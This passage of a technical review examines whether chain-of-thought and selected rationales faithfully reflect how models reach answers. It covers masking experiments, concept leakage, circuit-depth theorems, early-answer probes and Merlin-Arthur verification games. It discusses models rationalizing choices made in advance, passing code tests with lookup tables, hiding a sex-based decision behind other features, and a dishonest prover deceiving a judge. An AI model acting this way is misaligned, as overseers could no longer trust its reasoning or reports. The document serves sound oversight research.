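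Leakage may also affect CASE's filler-token test, which replaces the rationale with dots, because the model can attend to the question while computing the dots' hidden states. On ARC-Easy, 36% of CASE's answers stayed the same after the replacement, while random guesses among four options would match about 25% of the time. Leakage through the dots could explain the difference, but the model could also be recognizing some correct options without the question.

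### Deleting the question from CASE

Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of keeping CASE's training but deleting the question before the answer step instead of masking it. Accuracy was 93.8% on ARC-Easy and 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 94.4% and 86.8% with the mask. These gaps amount to three and six questions out of 500, so the written reasoning and the options were nearly always enough.

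Yet deletion did worse on most of the faithfulness measures. On ARC-Easy, its filler-token score was .374 instead of .636, and its direct effect was .202 instead of .002. The direct effect is puzzling because replacing the question should not affect an answer step that never receives it. The 101 changed answers must have another cause, perhaps random sampling or new answer options that came with the new questions.

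Wang and colleagues prefer the mask because it preserves the states that the model formed while it could see the question. But those states can carry hidden information, and preserving them improved accuracy very little here. Although deletion scores worse, it gives a stronger guarantee to anyone who wants to check an answer against the written reasoning.

Information about the question that reaches the answer through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens may still affect few answers when the reasoning text is clear. Substituting a different question should change those states too, but with the mask in place it changed only one answer in 500 on ARC-Easy.

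### Masking only during training

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) applies the mask only during weight updates. In ordinary use, the answer can attend to the question again, so this method provides no access guarantee. It is meant to make the model less likely to use the direct path from question to answer. In another version, the answer can attend to the question even during updates, but training cannot strengthen that connection.

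They tested these methods on tasks that offer a shortcut. In one, arithmetic prompts included a professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. In another, a model repairing code could pass the visible tests by writing a table of the expected outputs. They report that such shortcuts were more apparent in the trained models' reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also give a reason for caution about measures that remove the reasoning and check the effect on the answer. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. They then blocked each model's answer from attending to its reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities shifted. This measure ranked the two models in the wrong order, while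 gradient-based measures ranked them correctly. CASE's filler-token test is different, but it also removes the reasoning and checks the effect, so it may have a similar weakness.

### Concept scores that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models, which score an input on named concepts (such as whether a bird has black wings) and then predict a label (such as the species) from the scores, can have the same fault. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on bird identification and on grading osteoarthritis. A score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to score handwritten digits on "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Their data contained no 4s or 5s,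 so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The second network was still right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing, because even a low score reflects how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5. Training the networks separately did not prevent this. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent it in this example, but a larger set of yes-or-no concepts can also carry extra information.

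*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training requires each component to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. The paper adds a penalty for that extra information. In one test, where the task was to identify an object's shape, the strongest penalty removed all measurable leakage about a relevant factor missing from the concept list. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from information outside the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept lists are rarely complete, and that some leakage is acceptable if the model still answers well after a person corrects its concepts. That standard is reasonable for a model that people need to correct,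 but a model can meet it even if its named concepts don't fully explain its predictions. A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had almost no measured leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

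## Tasks a model cannot solve without writing out the steps

A model can still be a dominant selector, choosing an answer before it writes the steps, even when the question is hidden from the answer step. Whether it can do this depends partly on the task. If reaching the answer takes more consecutive steps than the model can perform before it writes anything, it cannot reliably choose the right answer in advance.

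He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this idea into theorems about what a transformer can do without its written reasoning, which they call the chain.

### Why one pass allows only so many steps

A transformer produces each token with one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position can gather information from all earlier positions at once, but only from what the previous layer computed. A longer question adds parallel work within each layer, but no extra layers. Writing a token adds sequential steps, because the model then runs a new pass that takes the token as input.

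A model can still do many long calculations in one pass. If a question lists a hundred adjustments to a clock, each given in minutes, the model can add them up in a few layers because their order doesn't matter. Calculations are harder when the order matters and the steps can't be reduced to a total like this.

He and colleagues use a task of this kind, the word problem of a finite group. A group here is a set of moves in which any two moves in a row amount to a single move from the set, and every move can be undone. A "word" is a list of moves, and the problem is to find the single move equivalent to the whole list. Here is an invented example with five books on a shelf.

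| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1. Shift the first three books one place left, with the first going to third | B C A D E |
| 2. Swap the first two, and swap the last two | C B A E D |
| 3. Shift the last three one place left, with the third going to last | C B E D A |
| 4. Shift all five one place left, with the first going to last | B E D A C |
| 5. Swap first with third, and second with fourth | D A B E C |

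Doing move 2 before move 1 would have given A C B E D at that point instead of C B A E D, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough. All five moves belong to a group called A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. A guess is therefore right about 1.7% of the time.

The right-hand column is the chain, and each line depends only on the line above it and one new move. A model without a chain could combine neighboring moves in pairs, reducing 128 moves to 64, then 32, and so on, until one remains after seven rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list requires more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out.

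### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues describe a forward pass as a shallow circuit, meaning a network of simple logical gates whose depth stays the same as the input grows. The gates include a majority vote, which allows counting. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy such a circuit can reach:

ceilingₙ(d, s) = max over C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)],

where x is a random input of length n, y(x) is the correct answer, and C ranges over circuits of depth at most d with at most nˢ gates.

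Under the necessity theorem, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling if someone replaces its chain with text that doesn't depend on the original chain, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated. The passes that wrote the original chain then no longer affect its answer, so a shallow circuit could compute that answer from the question. On long lists of A₅ moves, the ceiling is almost exactly the 1.7% accuracy of random guessing. Extra dots don't help, because they add positions but no layers.

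By the same reasoning, no simple readout of the model's internal state before its first written token can give the right A₅ answer much more often than chance on a long enough list. A model that is usually right on such lists therefore cannot have settled its answers in advance. A model could still commit to a guess and write steps to support it, but the guess would nearly always be wrong.

A related theorem shows that a fixed number of passes can't produce, even approximately, the chains of a model that solves A₅ perfectly. Any such shallow process must produce chains that differ from the model's by at least 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

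The locality theorem concerns the end of the chain. The model produces a short answer in one or a few more passes, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute that answer from the question and the finished chain. Any work that needs many consecutive steps must happen earlier. But the circuit can still use the question, so the chain could, for instance, stop one move early and leave the last move to the answer step. Locality is therefore not a bottleneck, and it does not guarantee that the chain alone is sufficient to produce the answer.

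These results hold however the model was trained, but they assume a fixed number of layers and a numerical precision that grows only slowly with the input. They also don't specify how long a list must be before a particular model fails. The chance-level ceiling for A₅ also assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, roughly that fixed-depth circuits with counting cannot do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can. He and colleagues list this as an open conjecture. Standard conjectures can fail. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different assumption about hard computing problems.

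There are limits that need no conjecture, but they are less useful. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer with L layers fails at applying L functions in sequence if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head and p the number of bits per stored number. With four layers, eight heads of size 64 and 16 bits, the left side is 8,192. The inequality then holds only if n has more than 250,000 digits, so the proof implies nothing about inputs of realistic length.

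### Small transformers with and without a chain

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on four groups. Some models learned to write every intermediate result. Others answered in one pass, after training that supplied the correct running result at every position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Ceiling | With chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain, 128 moves |
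|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℤ₆₀: clock arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 100 |
| A₄ × ℤ₅: order matters, but a shallow method exists | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 25 |
| S₅: all 120 rearrangements of five objects | 1.7 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| A₅: the 60 even rearrangements | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The A₅ row agrees with the theorem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer didn't change the pattern. On lists of 32 moves, models trained this way were right 71% to 80% of the time with their chain and less than 2% without it.

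With more layers, a model can follow more moves without writing out the steps. Models with two, four and eight layers tracked the order correctly for about 8, 30 and 110 moves respectively, however long the list was.

The ℤ₆₀ row shows why a drop in accuracy without the chain doesn't prove that the task requires one. A model can solve this task perfectly in one pass, yet a model trained to write a chain fell to chance without it, because its training had made it depend on the text.

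Training also seems to explain why accuracy stayed at chance when He and colleagues trained models to write only every second result, or fewer. Combining two moves in one pass should have been easy for four layers, since models without a chain could follow about 30.

### Reasoning models without their chains

He and colleagues also gave four Qwen3 models the A₅ problem in words, as rotations of an object. The largest, Qwen3-32B, was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. When dots replaced the chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length.

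But the scores fell just as far on ℤ₆₀ and A₄ × ℤ₅, where the ceiling is 100% and He and colleagues had expected little or no drop. A model should also be able to track four rotations in one pass, since a small eight-layer transformer tracked about 110. The experiment therefore shows that these models rely on their chains for this problem, but not that computational limits force them to.

Nobody knows the limit of what models can solve on mathematics benchmarks without writing out the steps. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the harder AIME competition problems from 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

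Keeping part of the chain preserved some accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% of the 2024 AIME problems when given the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain. The kept text already contained the correct answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems. The model was apparently right mostly when it could copy the answer, and the answers appeared gradually over the chain.

He et al. warn against overinterpreting a drop in accuracy after the chain is truncated or shuffled. They prove that two models can write identical chains but respond to shuffling in opposite ways, because their answer steps differ. Only erasing the chain guarantees a drop, and only for a model that had scored above the ceiling. A high score on CASE's filler-token measure therefore shows that a model used its reasoning, but not that it needed to.

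### Answers available early

Many questions don't require a long sequence of dependent steps. For these, a model may compute the answer, or some indication of it, before writing it out.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested whether a model's internal state predicts if its chain of thought will succeed. They collected mathematics problems from three datasets, and the model had solved half of these problems correctly with a chain. For each dataset and model (Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B), they trained a small network on 10,000 internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On about 1,000 new problems each, the networks predicted with 60% to 76.4% accuracy whether the chain would succeed, compared with 50% for guessing.

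BERT, which received only the text, scored 53.5% to 69.1%. Predictions from the internal states were 1.6 to 7.3 points better, which suggests that much of the signal was in the wording of the problem. The internal states might also predict success because they reflect how hard the problem is, rather than because they contain the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial chains of thought. They stopped each chain at many points and used three methods: a trained probe that used the model's internal states up to that point, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and another language model that read the text so far and could reply that it did not yet indicate an answer.

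On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed a choice. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

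Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy, so much of the text on easy questions was unnecessary for the answer. But some of the written reasoning was genuine, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also recorded large changes.

A probe can also pick up the next word a model will write rather than a decision it has made. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. On MMLU, with a different model and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate,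 which supports Boppana and colleagues' finding for recall questions.

The right answer can also be recoverable when the chain goes wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested this on GSM8K by copying single hidden states from a chain into a run without one, trying the chain's tokens one at a time in about half the layers. It reports that at least one copy led to the right answer for 99.5% of questions with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. Only about a fifth to a third of individual copies succeeded, and the success rate was higher when the original chain was correct. The successful runs often wrote out new reasoning first, so the copied state may have prompted the model to solve the problem instead of containing the solution.

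The ceiling offers even less protection when the output is a choice that needs little calculation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Shifting the model's internal state along the direction associated with that choice reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalized the new choice. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can abstain from acting, found that until the end of the reasoning, internal states predicted the decision no better than the text did.

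A developer could try to calculate how much a model can do without writing out steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. To solve a task that needs more steps than the bound, a model would have to do some of the work in the text. But nobody knows how many steps a decision on a loan application needs, and rejecting an applicant because of one sentence may take very few.

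### Whether the steps mean what a reader thinks

The theorems of He and colleagues do not require readable text. In the bookshelf example, a model could write "apple" for B C A D E and "pear" for C B A E D. The chain would be just as necessary, but a reader would learn nothing from it without the list of code names.

Models can benefit from even ordinary prose in a different way than people do. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with finished rationales and rearranged the text before the models answered. In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9% without a rationale and 84.2% with an intact one. It was 83.5% with the sentences in random order, 69.6% with all the words in random order, and 78.3% when the words were shuffled in groups of three.

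Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, and Wikipedia passages on the same topics gave almost no benefit. The models evidently used something specific to the rationale, but their performance depended little on the order of the argument, which a person checking the reasoning would try to follow.

He and colleagues likewise found that shuffling sentences lowered scores on the mathematics benchmarks by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling tokens hurt as much as erasing the chain, perhaps because their models had to produce a number instead of choosing from a list. Both studies rearranged the text only after it was complete. The order could matter much more while a model is writing, when each step may depend on the one before.

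## A verifier that hears from an honest and a dishonest selector

When a task needs little calculation, the limits in the previous section do not stop a producer from working out the answer before it selects anything. Merlin-Arthur classifiers are instead designed for producers that may be dishonest. Developers train the answerer against a producer that tries to mislead it, then use the answerer's error rates to calculate how informative the rationales must be.

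*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. Arthur, the answerer, receives one feature of the input, such as a patch of an image, and either names a class or replies "Don't know!". The feature comes from either Merlin, the honest selector, or Morgana, the dishonest one, and Arthur isn't told which. Training rewards Merlin when Arthur names the right class and Morgana when he names the wrong one. Both selectors see the whole input and can send only features that are in it. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a protocol in complexity theory in which a prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur, that a claim is true.

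### Boats and islands

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Training might go as follows.

1. With only Merlin and Arthur, a code can develop. Merlin sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur learns to read them that way. Arthur is always right, although neither patch indicates the class.
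2. Morgana exploits the code. Given a photograph of a boat, it sends the sky, and Arthur answers "island".
3. Arthur learns to reply "Don't know!" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin can no longer get the right answer with either patch, so it has to send something that distinguishes the classes, such as a sail or a palm tree.

The one-pixel code for digits would fail the same way, because an image of an 8 also has a pixel in the position that stands for 3. REAL-X also prevents such codes, and the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained closely resembles Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues add a way to quantify the outcome.

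### Completeness, soundness and precision

Write c(x) for the true class of input x, which is either 1 or −1. A is Arthur, M is Merlin and M̂ is Morgana. Completeness is the probability that Arthur is right with Merlin's feature, and soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. With ε_c and ε_s for the error rates in whichever class is worse,

P[A(M(x)) = c(x)] ≥ 1 − ε_c and P[A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)] ≤ ε_s.

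A reply of "Don't know!" counts as a failure when Merlin sent the feature and as a success when Morgana did. An Arthur that always gave this reply would be perfectly sound but useless, so neither soundness nor completeness is very informative without the other.

Precision measures the feature itself. Take the feature that Merlin selects from an input y, find every input that contains it, and work out what share of them belong to y's class. Averaged over all y, this is

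Pr(M) = E_y [ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ) ].

A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, and a sail that appears only in photographs of boats has a precision of 1. A code cannot raise a feature's precision, because precision is calculated over every input that contains the feature, whether or not Merlin would select it there.

Average precision then gives a lower bound on the average mutual information between the class and the presence of Merlin's feature:

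average information ≥ H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)),

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the two classes are equally common, H(c) is 1 bit. For a precision of 0.95,

H_b(0.95) = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29,

so the feature carries at least about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed. At a precision of 0.8 the guarantee falls to 0.28 bits, and at 0.5 to nothing.

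These are averages, so some features may be much worse. But an average precision of 0.95 implies that, for at least 80% of inputs, Merlin's feature has a precision of 0.75 or more.

### The theorem for an ideal Morgana

Precision usually can't be measured directly. In complex data, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably appear only once in the dataset, so there is nothing to compare it with. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive guarantees about precision from Arthur's errors.

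Their first theorem assumes that Morgana finds a misleading feature whenever one exists. Let E be the set of inputs on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin cannot get the right answer or because Morgana can get the wrong one. For a given Merlin, define

ε_M = min over A of max over M̂ of P[x is in E],

which is the failure rate of the best possible Arthur against the best possible Morgana. The theorem states that there is a set D′, covering at least 1 − ε_M of the data, on which Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1.

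To prove this, we take the best Arthur and remove every input in E. Suppose two of the remaining inputs belong to opposite classes and both contain the feature Merlin sends for the first. Arthur names the first input's class when he receives that feature, so Morgana could send it from the second input and get the wrong answer. But then the second input would already have been removed.

An ε_M of 2% doesn't guarantee a precision of at least 98% over the whole dataset, because the few inputs outside D′ may contain many of Merlin's features.

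### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a set of fourteen images. The first class has six images, each of a different fish, and one image of six fruits. The second has six images, each of a single fruit, and one image of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur accepts these as proof.

This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, so its error rate is 2/14, or 1/7. Yet every fish appears in exactly two images, one from each class, so its precision is 0.5 and on its own it provides no information about the class. The theorem still holds because, without the crowded images, fish appear only in the first class.

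Here a group of features is spread over many inputs in one class and packed into a few in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation, or κ. For a single fish z, compare how often it appears among the images that contain any fish:

κ(z) = P(contains z | second class, has a fish) / P(contains z | first class, has a fish) = 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6.

A dataset's κ is the worst case over both classes and all groups of features, which is also 6 here. It cannot exceed the number of possible features in one input. That limit is 784 if features are single pixels in a 784-pixel image and 2⁷⁸⁴ if a feature can be any set of pixels, so it is rarely useful. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that any given dataset has a small κ. They conjecture that when κ is large, the features that exploit it would be computationally hard for Merlin to find.

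### The theorem for imperfect players

A real Morgana will miss some misleading features. The second theorem allows for this through α, the relative success rate. Consider only inputs that contain a feature Merlin successfully uses for some class. α compares how often Morgana gets Arthur to name that class when it is wrong with how often Merlin does so when it is right, taking the worse of the two classes. With B for the ratio of the larger class to the smaller,

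Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

None of the players has to be optimal, and features may be correlated. But there must be two classes, and every input must have one definite class. The result also depends on κ and α. The table shows the guarantee when the two classes are equally common.

| ε_c and ε_s (each) | κ/α | Precision, at least | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
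| 2.5% | 1 | .95 | .71 bits |
| 5% | 1 | .90 | .53 bits |
| 5% | 6 | .71 | .13 bits |
| 10% | 1 | .80 | .28 bits |
| 10% | 2 | .72 | .14 bits |
| 10% | 6 | .50 | 0 |

So with error rates of 10%, a κ as large as in the fish example leaves no guarantee. In that example, where both errors are 1/7, the formula gives a minimum of 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.5. Assuming that κ was 1 would have given a false minimum of 0.71.

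### Hiding a biased decision

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game stops a system from concealing discrimination. They trained the classifier on census records to accept only men. Merlin sent a single feature of each person, and they penalized Merlin for sending "sex".

Without Morgana's influence on Arthur's training, Merlin hid the real criterion by sending education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required soundness, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide the criterion again, but completeness then dropped to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

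For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same task and penalized them whenever an explanation method highlighted "sex". The networks still identified sex about 98% of the time, and none of the six popular methods tested highlighted "sex" strongly. A network that never received "sex" was right only 75% of the time, so the others were clearly using it.

The second experiment checked the formula on handwritten digits, using 2s and 4s in one test and 6s and 9s in another. These images are simple enough for small features to recur, so the researchers could estimate precision directly. One feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s. The calculated minimum was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but much too low for very small ones. One reason was that Arthur tended to fail on one of the two classes when it received few pixels,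 and the formula uses Arthur's performance on the worse class.

The researchers could not measure κ or α and assumed that both were modest constants. Their results on these digits are consistent with that assumption but do not establish it for other data.

With five digit classes and no Morgana, Merlin and Arthur kept their errors low by exchanging small, uninformative selections. With Morgana, their errors rose for small selections, as one would expect if they could no longer rely on a code.

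### Earlier games and their gaps

Two groups proposed adversarial training for rationales in 2019. Yu and colleagues wanted to stop a selector and classifier from sharing a code. They sent the selected text to one classifier and the leftover text to an opponent, and trained the selector to leave the opponent nothing useful. Chang and colleagues gave each class an honest and a dishonest selector, along with a verifier that accepts or rejects their evidence. Their analysis assumed independent features and gave no numerical bound.

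According to Wäldchen and colleagues, the leftover-text method can still allow the selector and the cooperating classifier to use a code. They construct four film reviews in which every selected feature and every leftover appears once in each class. The selector includes the word "The" to signal that the meaning of "good" or "bad" should be reversed, so the cooperating classifier is always right, while the opponent can do no better than chance.

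In 2021 Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which a verifier learns to accept only evidence that an untrusted prover cannot fake. They studied when training converges to perfect completeness and soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues object that many problems have no perfect strategy if the evidence must be short. Their bound applies to the players at any point in training, even before it converges.

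It also matters that Arthur never receives both producers' features together. In debate, a related proposal from 2018, the judge hears both sides. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a dataset in which every feature is equally common in both classes, so no single feature is informative about the class. If Arthur sees both features and Merlin always sends the smaller of the input's two values, Arthur can identify the input whatever Morgana adds, and makes no errors. If Arthur has to judge each feature alone, the best strategy for the same data has error rates of 1/3.

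### Sending concepts instead of pixels

Pixel selections are hard to train on large photographs and hard for people to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) has the selectors choose named concepts instead. For photographs, a pretrained network scores the image on a fixed list of concepts taken from captions. Merlin and Morgana each pick 32 concepts, and Arthur classifies the image using only the scores of the chosen concepts. Merlin does not receive the correct label when the system is in use, so completeness here is ordinary accuracy.

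The table compares this system with a pixel-based Merlin-Arthur classifier and a standard image network. The first three datasets contain photographs, and the last two contain computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

| Dataset | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 81.5 |
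| ImageNet-1k | 67.0 | 99.9 | 35.1 | 99.7 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic | 75.4 | 97.9 | 42.6 | 97.7 | 65.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.9 | 100 | 96.6 | 99.99 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.9 | 100 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 98.7 |

The concept system was far more accurate than the pixel version on photographs, and it beat the standard network on two of the three photograph datasets. But the comparison with the pixel version is uneven because on CIFAR-100 that version had to classify from 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels, whereas each concept score summarizes the whole image. The pixel version also had 96% soundness with only 15% accuracy, so soundness means little on its own.

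Turan and colleagues did not calculate the information bound. To measure precision, they would need different images with identical scores on every selected concept, but continuous scores almost never match exactly. A set of 32 exact scores practically identifies one photograph, so its precision could be near 1 even if the concept names were unrelated to the class.

Another experiment tested whether the game discourages shortcuts, using scenes in which an irrelevant feature, such as gray cubes, accompanied one class during training but not in the test. With no clean training examples, the concept system scored 94.2% on CLEVR-Hans3, and a similar concept model trained without Morgana scored 95.0%. When 1% of the examples were clean, the concept system scored 97.1% and the other model 94.8%. The lack of improvement without clean examples makes sense, because a feature that always accompanies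 a class in the training data is informative about that class there, and Morgana has no counterexample to use.

### Language models as Arthur

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) apply the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents in *Bounding Hallucinations*. They hide one word or sentence at a time and measure how Arthur's answer probabilities change. Merlin then hides 60% of the text to best support the correct answer, and Morgana hides 60% to make a wrong answer most likely. Arthur trains on both versions and the original document.

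On HotpotQA, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's soundness (how often it avoided wrong answers on Morgana's documents) was 24% after standard fine-tuning and 92% after Merlin-Arthur training. Its accuracy on the original documents was similar, at 84% and 86%. On TriviaQA, however, the same model's soundness was lower after Merlin-Arthur training, at 85% compared with 92% after standard fine-tuning.

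Deiseroth and colleagues convert these errors into a score for how much of the answer provably came from the document. Their formula omits κ and α from the second theorem, which amounts to assuming that κ/α is 1. They count only questions that Arthur answers correctly from the original document. For the Qwen model on HotpotQA, the score rose from 0 to 0.37.

Some of the other scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. For the smallest model on TriviaQA, both training methods gave a completeness of 99% and a soundness of 91%. The formula yields about 0.55 for both, but the reported scores are 0.03 and 0.29. Something besides completeness and soundness must have affected the scores, so the error rates are safer to rely on.

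The deployed model also has no rationale. Merlin and Morgana take part only in training and testing, so in deployment Arthur reads the whole retrieved text. The score concerns whether answers depend on the documents, and a user cannot tell which sentence an answer came from.

In an Aleph Alpha post also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, describes a test on the case file for a German hydrogen pipeline. The file did not settle 22 of 100 legal questions. A model trained with the game recognized 20 of these, compared with 11 for the same model trained without it and 16 for Claude Opus 4.8. The test is small and each model answered once, but the evidence was missing from the file itself rather than withheld by Morgana.

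Other recent work uses written arguments as the evidence. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second, the translator, turns the solution into a proof that a verifier can check. In half of the training cases, the translator has to argue for a wrong answer and is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. The paper gives a theorem that the players are at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver's output and the verifier is complete and sound, but real training may stop well short of equilibrium.

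*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) directly tests a dishonest prover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and argued for wrong ones, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 judged its arguments. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of cases. The rate rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense. These figures cover only two strategies, and a prover that learned from its failures might succeed more often.

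### A Morgana that is too weak

Measured soundness depends on the Morgana used to measure it. If Morgana misses misleading features that Merlin can find, Arthur appears sounder than it is.

Wäldchen and colleagues give an extreme example, restated here with invented numbers. Images in the first class have exactly twenty bright pixels, whose values add up to 1,000. Each has a counterpart in the second class with the same twenty pixels and hundreds of others. Merlin sends the twenty pixels for the first class and any twenty-one bright pixels for the second. Arthur checks the sum or the count and is always right. But the twenty pixels appear equally often in both classes, so they carry no information about the class. To exploit this, Morgana would have to search the hundreds of bright pixels in a second-class image for twenty that add up to 1,000. This is a version of the subset-sum problem,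 which can take impractically long to solve.

Real data is unlikely to be so awkward, but nobody has a general way to measure α. For small tables, Morgana can try every possible selection. Choosing seven features out of fourteen, for example, gives only 3,432 options. For larger inputs, Turan and colleagues give Merlin and Morgana the same architecture and treat this as indirect evidence that they are equally strong. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring system with a separate Morgana. This would work only if the auditor's Morgana had as much computing power as the company's Merlin.

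Parcalabescu, by contrast, writes that a weak Morgana only makes the score pessimistic. This claim relies on a stricter definition of soundness, under which Arthur must abstain on Morgana's documents. If Morgana leaves the decisive sentence in place, Arthur will probably answer correctly, and the stricter definition counts that as an error. But a weak Morgana could also leave text so obviously irrelevant that abstaining is easy, and the score would then be too high. Under the original definition, a weak Morgana always makes Arthur look better.

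### More than two classes

The theorems cover only two classes. Turan and colleagues extend them by treating each class as a separate question, such as "coffee mug or anything else?". This gives a guarantee for each question, but not for the final choice among a thousand classes. It also makes the two sides of each question very unequal, at about 999 to 1 on ImageNet, which weakens the bound. Deiseroth and colleagues use a similar reduction, with the correct answer as one class and all other answers as the second.

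### An informative feature that Merlin did not use

Even a perfect score would not show why Merlin selected a feature. In Wäldchen and colleagues' published training algorithm, both producers receive the image and its correct label. Merlin therefore starts from the answer and searches for evidence that Arthur will accept, which makes it a dominant selector by design.

The game does limit what such a selector can do. In the earlier invented example, the selector highlighted "disappointed" because of "Iran". Morgana could send "disappointed" from any of the 400 positive reviews that contain it. Arthur would then have to stop accepting the word as proof of a negative review, and Merlin would have to send stronger evidence.

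But suppose another review contains both "Iran" and "unwatchable", and 95% of reviews with the word "unwatchable" are negative. Merlin could choose "negative" because of "Iran" but send "unwatchable". That word is good evidence, so Morgana can seldom exploit it, and the reader never learns that Merlin relied on "Iran".

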